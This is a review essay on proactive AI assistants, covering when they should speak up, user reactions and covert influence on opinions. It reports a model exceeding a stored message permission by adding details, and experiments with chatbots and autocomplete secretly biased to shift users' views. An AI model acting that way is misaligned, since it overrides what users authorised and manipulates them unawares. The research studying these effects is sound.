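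Yang and colleagues tested ProAgent on 92 hours of recordings from 20 volunteers in five cities. The volunteers watched their own videos afterwards and marked the periods when they would have accepted help, and what kind. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average, so a delay of a few seconds hardly matters. Compared with five other systems, ProAgent's timing was up to 27.7% more accurate, with up to 20.5% fewer false detections and 9.2% fewer missed needs. A wearer can't work out from these comparisons how many useless prompts to expect in a day.

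Removing the filters nearly doubled the number of suggestions shown but barely changed the system's F1 score, a standard measure that combines the share of suggestions that were wanted with the share of needs that the system detected. A wearer would surely notice nearly twice as many suggestions, so F1 doesn't capture a change that matters a great deal to them.

Some mistakes came from misjudging how useful help would be. For example, ProAgent offered to compare prices for someone who wanted this only for expensive items, and showed bus times at stops the wearer rarely used. It had recognised the situation correctly but overestimated b. Wearers could correct it by speaking, and it stored the corrections as notes, such as not to show bus times at a particular stop when the wearer was only passing. This reduced false detections by 5.8%.

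Other apparent mistakes may have been correct decisions. A volunteer who has been sitting for a long time might not mark the moment as one that calls for a reminder to get up, but might accept the reminder on seeing it. People don't always know in advance what help they want, so it is hard to define what p is the probability of.

### Learning from simulated people

ProAgent needs feedback to learn what each wearer wants, but its early mistakes could put people off before it has learned enough. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, tried to avoid this problem by first training an assistant on simulated people. They took 1,000 fictional adults from a collection based on American census statistics and had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. At various points, an assistant proposed help, and the simulated person said whether it was appropriate and what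 they would have preferred. This produced about 100,000 examples.

The researchers used the examples to train Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Each example was labelled with the kinds of preference involved, such as when the person accepts interruptions and how much they let the assistant do alone. The assistant then adapts to its actual user, who can accept, reject or ignore each suggestion and can also rate it. The software uses this feedback to adjust the model's internal activity as it runs, without retraining it.

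The main timing score is the share of moments at which the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched what the simulated user wanted. It rose from 0.140 before training to 0.817 after training on the labelled examples, and to 0.875 with individual feedback. The starting score is strangely low, since tossing a coin would score about 0.5. If the untrained model was giving valid answers, doing the opposite of what it chose would have scored 0.860. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence of the trained assistant's judgement than it seems.

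The score also depended heavily on which model simulated the user. The assistant scored 0.875 with users simulated by GPT-4.1, which had helped create its training data, but 0.546 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.404 with Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the users simulated by Llama gave it the highest ratings for overall quality. The assistant had apparently learned a good deal about how GPT-4.1 simulates people, but perhaps less about real people. Using more simulated people didn't necessarily help, as 100 worked about as well as 1,000.

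Xuan and colleagues also showed 34 real people pairs of responses to everyday situations, without saying which came from the trained assistant. The participants preferred the trained assistant's response in 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. This suggests that some of the training carried over to real preferences, but they judged short illustrated stories rather than interruptions to their own day.

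### How good is the judgement of current models?

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of general-purpose models. It uses 50 fictional people with email, calendars, chats, contacts, payment records and files, and 400 scenarios in which a need gradually emerges. At various points, a model could search the records and then do nothing, alert the user, prepare something or act. Twenty human annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, and could accept silence as the right response or reject help that came too early or went too far.

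Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.88% of its responses acceptable, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.75%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model that anyone can download and run, got 56.63%. Across all ten models, 61.20% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far.

The two best models also held back most often, each taking no action in about 30% of its responses, while most of the others did so in less than 5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, intervened far more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash at the same points in the scenarios. The extra interventions gained it 5.9 percentage points when annotators accepted the help, but lost it 20.7 points when it should have stayed silent.

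Gemini 3.8 Flash often searched the records at length before deciding to do nothing. Annotators accepted 59.0% of alerts from models that had read something relevant in the files or databases, compared with 40.8% of other alerts. This fits Horvitz's rule, because evidence moves p closer to 0 or 1, which makes a serious mistake less likely.

Even a well-timed message can go beyond what the user has authorised. In one scenario, the stored permission allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning. The extra details may have made the message more useful, but the annotator rejected it as excessive. Treating permission as a hard limit is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

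Performance in everyday use could well be worse than in these tests. Every scenario was built around a need, but on many real days no need arises, and any alert is a false alarm. Pei and colleagues also reset each scenario between decisions, so nobody became irritated by repeated alerts. The annotators had broadly similar backgrounds, and people with other habits might disagree with them about when an assistant should speak up.

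### Who sets the values, and whose costs count?

To use Horvitz's rule, someone has to decide how bad an unwanted email is. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or directly set the two thresholds for asking and acting. Many people could say that an assistant should be almost certain an email is wanted before sending it, though few could say whether to rate the harm of an unwanted one at 30 or 50.

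In newer systems, other people's choices often set these values without anyone writing them down. Yang and colleagues, for example, chose some of ProAgent's settings partly to get the best F1 score. A system with accurate probabilities gets its best F1 by speaking whenever p is above half of that best score. F1 can't exceed 1, so this threshold can't exceed 0.5. Choosing settings this way therefore means assuming that unwanted help never does more harm than wanted help does good. That assumption may be fine for price comparisons, but it would be a bad one for sending emails. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), which describes an assistant that listens to conversations, makes the choice more explicit by reporting performance at different false-alarm rates and leaving whoever deploys the system to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

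The company behind a commercial assistant usually sets these values, and it may count its own benefits too. Suppose an interruption has a cost of 2 and a followed shopping suggestion has a benefit of 6 for the user. If the company added its commission, worth 4 units, to that benefit, the threshold for speaking up would drop from 0.25 to 0.17. Users would get more suggestions that weren't worth the interruption to them, and they couldn't tell why from any single suggestion.

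It is also easy to overlook that unrequested help may have drawbacks even when the help is good. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) found that people imagining a work task felt more threatened by unrequested help than by help they had asked for. If unrequested help does have this drawback, b should be lower than the practical value of the help.

Horvitz's rule includes only the effects on the user, but an interruption may also bother other people. Suppose the assistant reads its reminder aloud in a car with three passengers, and each of them loses 1 unit whenever it speaks, whether or not the driver wants the reminder. Including their losses raises the threshold for speaking from 0.25 to 0.63. These losses surely should count, since the interruption annoys the passengers just as much as if they owned the assistant.

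Bystanders' privacy is harder to include in the decision to speak, because recording people intrudes on them even if the assistant then says nothing. The assistant should weigh that intrusion earlier, when it decides whether to switch on the microphone or camera. Lights or sounds that signal recording, which Yang and colleagues suggest for ProAgent, wouldn't give bystanders' interests any weight in that decision.

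### Why an accepted suggestion may not have helped

An assistant could try to learn b and c from which suggestions its user accepts, since companies can count acceptances easily. But b is the difference that the help makes, and people often accept suggestions to do what they were about to do anyway. An acceptance can therefore seem to show that someone wanted the help even when it made no difference.

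Suppose one assistant makes 100 suggestions and its user accepts 90, but would have done 85 of them anyway. Another also makes 100, and its user accepts 40, but would have done only 10 of those anyway. The first has the higher acceptance rate, but the second changed what its user did six times as often (30 times versus 5). Tang and colleagues add that a high acceptance rate can come from choosing users who are easy to please, or from persuasive default options. People may also accept a suggestion and regret it later.

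Acceptance data is also one-sided, because users can reject a poor suggestion but usually give no feedback when the assistant wrongly stays silent. An assistant that learned only from acceptances would come to favour the moments when people readily say yes, which may not be when they most need help.

Questionnaires don't fully solve this. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, point out that researchers have validated the common usability questionnaires only for reactive systems. The questionnaires often overlook whether the system chose a good moment and whether users felt they had consented to what it did. None of the 13 representative studies and datasets that Tang and colleagues compare follows the same people over a long period to see whether they end up better off.

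A better test is to withhold some suggestions at random and compare the results, which Tang and colleagues recommend where it is safe and ethical. Withholding accident warnings would be wrong, but the test could work for television refunds. If 80 of 100 owners claimed the refund after an alert, and 30 of 100 claimed it without one, the alerts would account for 50 of the 80 refunds.

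## When does unrequested help work better than help on request?

To ask for help, people have to know that they need it, think of asking, and be able to say what they want. An assistant that speaks first can help someone who can't do one of these things, which is the main argument for proactive assistance. Experiments give this argument some support, but they also show that people can resent unrequested help that they would have welcomed if they had asked for it.

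### Needs that people can't put into a request

London and colleagues object that using reactive assistants takes abilities that cognitive decline erodes, and this objection applies to more than setting reminders. They imagine Ann, a woman in her seventies whose doctor suspects diabetes. Ann arranges to have breakfast with her daughter on the morning of a medical appointment. Three days before the appointment, the doctor's office calls to say that she mustn't eat for 12 hours beforehand. Calendar software that checks only for overlapping times won't detect a problem, whereas a human carer would move the breakfast to lunchtime. Ann could ask a reactive assistant whether the breakfast clashes with the appointment, but to think of asking, she would already need to have nearly worked out the answer.

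Some needs arise because something expected doesn't happen. If a laboratory forgets to send Ann's blood test results, no event will prompt her to ask about them. A relative could keep track, but not everyone has one who can, and some people feel that relying on relatives makes them less independent.

An assistant could also fail Ann. When her doctor brings up sweets again, Ann asks what she has to lose, meaning that she will see the dietitian the doctor had suggested at earlier visits. An assistant that summarised only the literal words would miss this commitment, and Ann might never notice the omission. Asking her to check the summary would again rely on her memory. London and colleagues wrote this in 2023, and a current language model with records of the earlier visits might well understand the remark. But they didn't test an assistant, so their argument shows that help on request is inadequate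 for some people, not that unrequested help is adequate.

People without cognitive decline have similar needs. The owner of the television in OpenAI's example would have had to check the price for weeks to know to ask about a refund. Yang and colleagues point out that people who are walking, talking or in a meeting may miss a chance to get help because their attention is elsewhere. And a programmer who has made a mistake usually doesn't know it's there.

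### Do programmers work better with unrequested help?

Programming is convenient to study because the software has access to all of the work and automatic tests can score it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, gave 65 students 40 minutes of Python programming tasks. Each student spent half the time with an ordinary chat assistant and half with one that also made suggestions unasked. The proactive assistant waited until the student had stopped typing for five seconds, and left at least 20 seconds between suggestions. If the student ran code that produced an error, the assistant responded immediately. Suggestions appeared as one-line summaries that the student could expand or ignore.

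Students passed 18% more tests with the simplest proactive version, and 90% of those who tried it preferred it to the ordinary chat. A second version could also show how a suggestion would change the code. Students passed 12% more tests with it, and 80% preferred it to the ordinary chat. A third version waited only five seconds between suggestions and showed five at a time instead of three. Students passed about 12% more tests with this version too, but only 47% preferred it, and many found it distracting or annoying.

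These gains may have come mostly from the assistant's access to the student's code rather than from its initiative. The ordinary chat couldn't see the code, so students had to copy it in or describe it. One called the chat "pretty useless because it didn't have any of the context". A chat assistant that could read the code but waited for questions might have done nearly as well. But initiative probably helped somewhat, since one participant said the proactive assistant "suggested things I didn't consider and didn't know to ask for".

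*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes a closer comparison. Eighteen computer science students each used three versions of an assistant with the same model and basic instructions. The first responded only to requests. The second also sent messages and edited code without being asked. The third did all this and also showed its own cursor and a short description of what it was doing, and could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

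The students completed 50 of the 54 tasks in the allotted half hour, and no version made them significantly faster. They took about 19 seconds to absorb each response from the two proactive versions, compared with 34.5 seconds when they had to ask. That may reflect better-timed help, but many of the unrequested messages only acknowledged that the student had finished a piece of code, and such messages are quick to read. Students clearly found the proactive versions more disruptive. On a seven-point scale of disruption, they rated the reactive version 1.56, the second version 4.61 and the one with the visible cursor 3.78.

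The two experiments suggest that unrequested help can improve programmers' work, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the assistant offering help without being asked. Both used models that are now old. A better model would make fewer irrelevant suggestions, but even an excellent suggestion can interrupt someone's train of thought.

### When people can't say what they want

Someone may know that they want something different without knowing what. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, studied this problem in people bored with their social media feeds. Both researchers work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. In preliminary interviews, nine of 12 users said they wanted other content but couldn't name it. One explained, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of".

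Xie and Qi then gave 28 people feeds in which about 80% of the posts came from two or three categories, such as food and fashion. Half had a chat panel where the assistant asked how it could help and waited for a reply. The other half saw a button after about 20 posts. Tapping it opened a chat in which the assistant described the feed, mentioned other subjects the person had lingered on, and offered a few choices, such as more travel posts or a complete surprise. The assistant then gradually mixed new posts into the feed.

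People whose chat was started by the AI looked at 7.4 categories of content on average, compared with 4.1 for people whose chat waited for them to start. They also rated the effort lower, at 2.74 out of 7 instead of 4.52. Participants had also tried an ordinary search bar. The waiting chat brought more pleasant surprises than the search bar but didn't lead people to significantly more categories. Seven of the 14 people with the waiting chat didn't open it in the first five minutes. Four of them later said they hadn't known what to say, and three hadn't noticed the icon.

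The result doesn't isolate the effect of the AI speaking first, because only the AI-started chat offered choices to click. A panel that displayed the same choices and waited might have worked just as well. The AI also took less initiative than "AI-started" implies, since people had to tap a button before it said anything. Seeing more categories isn't necessarily a benefit, although people in the AI-started group also reported more pleasant surprises.

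Participants rated their control over the feed at 5.14 out of 7 when the AI started the chat and 4.89 when participants started it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .51). Xie and Qi conclude that the AI speaking first didn't make people feel less in control, but 14 people in each group are too few to establish that. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the true effect of the AI starting the chat could plausibly be anything from a loss of half a point to a gain of one point. A large loss of perceived control is therefore unlikely, at least with an assistant this polite, but a modest one remains possible.

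### When people would rather do it themselves

*Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant in a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming, or writing programs that do several things at once. By default, the assistant commented every time the player added a link to the board. The ten participants, all with computer science degrees, played one level with the assistant and another with a display of other players' solutions.

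Most players preferred the display, and at least five minimised or abandoned the assistant. Four objected to its interruptions. One complained that it gave feedback after every change, before they had finished making changes. Another said it "was telling me the answer before I asked it". Yet several of these players valued the same kind of explanation when they had looked for it themselves. For instance, the assistant could name a concept they had already worked out by trial and error.

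The study is small and compares the assistant with a different kind of tool, not with a version that helped only on request. Some of the frustration came from poor content, including a message about a piece the player had already removed. But the players' complaints about timing are easy to understand. People do puzzles because they want to find the answer themselves, so even a correct hint can spoil the enjoyment. In most other tasks they want the result, and help that produces it sooner is better. Learning a language, cooking for pleasure and choosing a present may be more like puzzles. An assistant could easily misjudge such activities, because someone enjoying a difficult puzzle looks a lot like someone who is stuck.

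### Why an offer of help can feel like criticism

Harari and Amir propose another reason people reject useful help. Many people take pride in doing their job well and without assistance. Help they have asked for doesn't challenge that pride much, because they decided they needed it. An unrequested offer can suggest that somebody else thinks they aren't coping. This challenges their view of themselves as capable or good, and psychologists call the resulting discomfort self-threat.

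In the first of two experiments, 761 American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. They read that either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor was helping them, and that they had either asked for the help or received an offer out of the blue. They then rated how threatened they felt, with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and how willing they would be to accept the help:

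| Source of help | Threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than requested help from both the colleague and ChatGPT, but the difference was much larger for the colleague. Whether people had asked for help accounted for about 7% of the variation in threat when the helper was the colleague, and less than 1% when it was ChatGPT. This is partly because people found ChatGPT's help somewhat threatening even when they had asked for it. They were about as willing to accept an unrequested offer from a colleague as help they had requested from ChatGPT.

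The second experiment, with 571 workers, used an imaginary PowerPoint assistant. Threat averaged 2.47 when people had asked for help, 2.93 when the assistant offered and waited for an answer, and 2.84 when it had already drafted the presentation. The last two figures don't differ significantly. Asking permission protects people from unwanted actions, but the offer itself implies that they need help.

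These effects are real but fairly small. Participants only imagined the help, and Harari and Amir measured what they said they would do, not whether they stopped using an assistant. Their explanation is less certain than the basic result. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept help, but they answered both sets of questions at the same time, so a general dislike of the offer could have influenced both. People also expect others to judge them on a client presentation. The threat may be smaller for help such as price alerts, because few people's self-respect depends on noticing a price drop themselves.

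### Advice that produces the opposite choice

Advice can also make people feel that someone is trying to decide for them. The psychologist Jack Brehm called the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened "reactance". In one of Brehm's examples, Mr Smith often plays golf on Sundays. One Sunday, Mrs Smith says he will have to play because she needs him out of the house, and he suddenly wants to potter in his workshop instead.

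Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, looked for this effect in 130 students choosing among descriptions of four granola bars. One attractive bar, C, was tastier and lower in calories than another, B. After the students considered which bar they might choose, they read a recommendation for or against one of these two. It came from either a health magazine or a participant in a shopping-centre taste test.

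When the magazine advised against bar C, 93% of students chose it, compared with 71% when the magazine recommended it. Students who read the negative advice also found the decision harder and were much less satisfied with it. Similarly, 87% chose C when the magazine recommended the inferior bar B, compared with 71% when it advised against B. The opinion of the person at the shopping centre made no significant difference.

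Each figure comes from only about 16 students, so a few people account for the gaps. All the students received advice they hadn't requested, so the experiment can't show whether they would have reacted differently to advice they had asked for. It does suggest that contradicting an existing preference can be counterproductive, and that an adviser's authority may increase the backlash. *Pushing Reactance Theory*, a later advice experiment with 955 people, supports the theory's account of how reactance develops.

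This could be a particular problem for an assistant that has learned its user's preferences. Reminding a user to claim a refund doesn't contradict anything they believe, but advising them not to buy a sofa they love does. If the assistant knows their bank balance, the credibility this gives it might make them buy the sofa anyway.

### Do people keep responding?

Most of the experiments above lasted less than two hours, while an assistant may offer help for years. The best evidence about longer use comes from HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* reports on 44 adults who used it for six weeks. Up to five times a day, at times the participants had chosen, the app randomly suggested a walk, suggested a break from sitting, or sent nothing. Researchers counted each person's steps over the next half hour. Randomising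 each of up to 210 decisions per person let them compare the same person's steps with and without a prompt.

A walking suggestion increased the number of steps people took in the next 30 minutes by an average of 24%, or 59 steps, which is little more than half a minute of walking. The increase was 107%, or 271 steps, at the start of the study, but it shrank over the following weeks. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. Steps after the 30 minutes weren't counted, so some people may just have taken a walk earlier than they would have otherwise.

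The HeartSteps researchers had expected the effect to fade. Veeva's *A Micro-Randomized Trial of HeartSteps*, a page about the trial's registration, lists this as a hypothesis, so the fading is less likely to be a chance pattern they noticed afterwards. *Daily Motivational Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity* reports a similar trial with 93 students. Daily texts may have increased their walking, but this effect also decreased with time.

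The effect may have faded because people got used to the prompts and ignored them. Some people hardly engage at all. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which analyses HeartSteps data on 37 people, leaves out ten who had never interacted with the app. But the effect may also have faded because the app taught people to walk without being prompted. They would then have walked more at times when it sent nothing, which would have shrunk the gap between prompted and unprompted half hours. The published averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

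A newer trial, HeartSteps II, extends the method to a year. According to its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, participants wear a Fitbit for at least ten hours a day while the app randomises its suggestions. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* analyses data from only ten of these participants, selected partly because less than 40% of their data was missing. People who had grown tired of the app were presumably less likely to qualify, so we can't conclude from this analysis whether typical users still respond after a year.

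HeartSteps compares prompts with no prompts, not with help on request. Its prompts also repeat advice people have heard many times before. Prompts that tell users something new, such as a lower price or a cancelled train, may keep working for longer. I expect reminders about diet, exercise and bedtime to lose their effect fastest, although no trial described here compares the two kinds of prompt.

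### Liking, performance and sense of control

Unrequested help has to be judged separately on performance and on preference, because people can do better with an assistant they dislike. In Chen and colleagues' study, students passed about as many extra tests with the most talkative version of the assistant as with a quieter version that far more of them preferred. People may also like an assistant that doesn't improve their performance. In a user study of the smart-glasses assistant ProAgent, 85% of 20 participants were satisfied and willing to use it in daily life, but this doesn't show that they got more done or would still want it after a month.

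Feeling interrupted is also different from feeling out of control. Students in *Assistance or Disruption?* found some versions of the assistant much more disruptive than others, but their ratings of control didn't differ significantly across the three versions. They were less aware of what the assistant was doing when it acted on its own without a visible cursor. Half of the students came to rely on the AI to write code while they reviewed it, and one noticed paying less attention to the details of what it wrote. Some of those who relied on it still felt in charge. People can therefore report a good deal of control over work they no longer follow closely, which leaves open whether feeling in control amounts to autonomy.

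### What makes unrequested help welcome?

The clearest evidence concerns timing. The assistant in *Assistance or Disruption?* intervened 398 times. Students used 53% of these interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. They responded best after pasting in several lines of code (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). Comments were a risky signal, though, because some students wrote them only as notes to themselves. Students who stopped typing were often thinking hard, although the designers had assumed they had attention to spare. These students wanted to try to solve the problem first and ask for help if they failed.

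*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in a five-day study of 15 professional programmers using their normal kind of software. They engaged most with suggestions that arrived just after they had saved a finished set of changes, and often dismissed those that arrived mid-task. Outside programming, the equivalent moment might be when someone ends a phone call or closes a document.

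None of these experiments varied the stakes, so the case for interrupting people about serious matters rests mostly on reasoning. Ann may have to postpone her appointment if she eats breakfast beforehand, and it would be worth annoying her to prevent that. Horvitz's threshold for intervening is based on the same reasoning. But high stakes can also make help harder to accept. A client presentation matters to someone's career, which is a reason to point out an error in it, but the person may take the correction badly for the same reason.

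Beginners may need unrequested help more than experts do. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference by experience with Python, but only 9% of their students were beginners, so they could easily have missed one. Whether people think they ought to be good at the task may matter more. The adviser's expertise also affects how people respond, and the granola experiment suggests that unwelcome advice can be more provoking when it comes from an expert.

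Wording probably matters, but the evidence is indirect. Harari and Amir's unrequested messages began with phrases like "Hey, let me help you with this", which implies that the person needs help. Xie and Qi's assistant began by describing the feed, and participants compared this to looking in a mirror. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to wording alone. Still, an assistant that tells Ann "the clinic says not to eat after ten tonight" gives her the fact she was missing without suggesting that she can't manage her calendar.

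People also seem more comfortable with unrequested help when they have chosen the settings. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compares people who pressed a button to get help while solving problems with people who got help on a timer. Both groups reported similar levels of control. The people with the timer could set how often the AI stepped in and how many moves it made, and one liked "being able to customize when it would jump in". HeartSteps users also chose the times of their prompts. The assistant in the puzzle game, however, commented on every move by default, and players had to find the off switch in a sidebar. Several students in Chen and colleagues' study asked for a way to turn suggestions on only when they wanted them.

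Software can also adjust its own settings. Xuan and colleagues had people respond to ten illustrated situations involving an assistant. People gave the assistant higher ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction when it adapted to their feedback, for example by learning to interrupt less during focused work. This could matter most to people like Ann, who may find it hard to choose such settings in advance.

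## Does constant advice change people without their noticing?

Suppose an assistant has advised a woman every day for three years. It has summarised the news for her, suggested where to eat, and pointed out mistakes in her spreadsheets before she looked for them. She now supports a higher minimum wage, goes to different restaurants, and catches fewer mistakes when she works alone. The assistant may have caused all, some or none of these changes. She can't easily tell, because she hasn't lived the same three years without it.

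Researchers can compare people who received advice with similar people who didn't, and then ask those who received it what they noticed. But the two results don't fit together neatly. A comparison shows how far a group moved on average, but usually not which members moved, so it can't tell us whether a particular person is wrong to say that the advice had no effect on them. People can also notice one thing and miss another. The woman might realise that her news summaries favour one side and still believe that she made up her own mind about wages. (Whether an unnoticed change wrongs anyone is a further question, since some such changes are improvements.)

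### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most persuasion experiments involve a single conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion over a much longer period. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot built to secretly argue against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

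Eight weeks of covert argument changed people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is so little that it hardly matters whether they noticed. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average.) The single open conversation changed them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were about the same size, the true effect of the covert arguments could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.12 standard deviations, and even 0.12 is only a third of the open conversation's effect.

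However, the average may reflect a larger effect on a few people, since many users probably never discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If only one in ten raised the topic, and the covert arguments moved those users as far as the open conversation moved people, the average shift would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly the observed shift. A tiny effect on everyone would produce the same average.

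Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't appeared outside them. These findings are more reassuring about ordinary chatbots than about always-on assistants, which can raise political topics such as the minimum wage unprompted. Users can still ignore these assistants, and they tend to respond less as prompts are repeated.

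### Writing with a biased assistant

Software can also influence people without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others used a writing assistant based on GPT-3. Whenever they paused, it suggested how to continue, and they could accept the suggestion word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media with some participants and against it with others.

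People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted stated opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly six times as much as eight weeks of covert argument did.

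On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant, so they weren't simply accepting whatever would finish the job. Those who spent four to six minutes writing still leaned towards the assistant's side in their posts, though less than the fastest writers did.

Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported its assigned side. Yet only 10% of participants who already agreed with that side, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, thought the suggestions were unbalanced.

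It's less clear that people underestimated the assistant's influence on them. About 34% of those who agreed with its side said that it had inspired or changed their argument, as did about 20% of those who disagreed. The survey results imply that the favourable assistant may have changed the answers of only about ten people in a hundred. The number of people who reported an influence may therefore be about right, although they may not be the people who were influenced.

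One reason people might miss a change in their own opinions is that they may remember their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was. Jakesch and colleagues didn't want participants to commit to a view before writing, so they waited until the end to ask what participants had thought about social media before the experiment. The assistant had shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation.

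The same effect appears with more divisive subjects. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of its bias.

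Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and that the shift occurred even in people who didn't accept the suggested text. The standard deviation on such a scale can't exceed two points, so the shift is at least a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Why did writing suggestions have a larger effect?

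The topic probably doesn't explain much of the difference between these results. Jakesch and colleagues chose their subject because few people have entrenched views on it, but people do have entrenched views on the death penalty. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people changed their minds readily enough when the AI argued openly.

The number of arguments people saw seems a more likely explanation. The covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, while the writing assistant offered one-sided suggestions at almost every pause. Other experiments suggest that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, but after coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length. A chatbot can't stay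 covert if it presents a long case on a subject its user mentioned in passing.

People who write with an assistant help make its argument. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that someone without a firm opinion may infer one from what they have just written. In support of this, Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that writing suggestions changed people's views more than ready-made arguments did in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. But the suggestions also affected people who accepted none of the text, so writing the AI's words can't be the whole explanation.

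Arguing back may protect people from being swayed, and they seem to do less of it with AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. People might argue even less with an assistant that sends them advice as notifications throughout the day.

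The timing of the survey could also matter. Jakesch and colleagues asked for opinions in the same session as the writing task, before the effect had time to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month. But timing alone is unlikely to explain why the covert chatbot was so much less persuasive than the open conversation. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, or four times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument.

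### Does it help to know?

In their experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues explained the assistant's bias to some participants before they wrote and to others afterwards. Neither explanation reduced the shift in attitudes, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. People may therefore be vulnerable to an assistant's bias even when they know about it.

Being open about an attempt to persuade may not weaken it either. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which an AI argues people out of conspiracy theories. When the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points, which wasn't detectably less than in the standard version. The effect was much weaker only when the AI had to argue without evidence. However, these participants had good reason to change their minds, and knowing that the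 AI was trying to persuade them didn't make its evidence any worse.

But people can't reliably tell when the evidence is bad. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could both raise and lower belief. Participants who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory rated the AI as more informative than the other participants did, and reported more trust in AI. A later correction reversed the effect, but outside an experiment someone has to realise that a correction is needed. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, so changing the assistant may work better than warning its user.

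Warnings have helped with a different kind of task, classifying images with advice from a biased AI. In two of the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people who received a warning followed the bad advice less often and made fewer errors. In the third, warned people still followed the advice while they had it, but they copied the AI's bias less when they later worked alone. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that some education can also help people resist AI influence on their opinions. Warnings may be more useful for images because people can look again and see that the AI is wrong, while someone writing about the death penalty has no similar check.

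A general disclosure may be too vague to help when an assistant uses sensors. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. Each participant had two conversations before the researchers told them the chatbot could use the sensors, and two afterwards.

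Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the sensor data. Afterwards, the difference was only 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. Across all conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those with sensor data and 26% of those without, and the disclosure did not clearly reduce this difference. One participant knew about the sensors but "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with the data.

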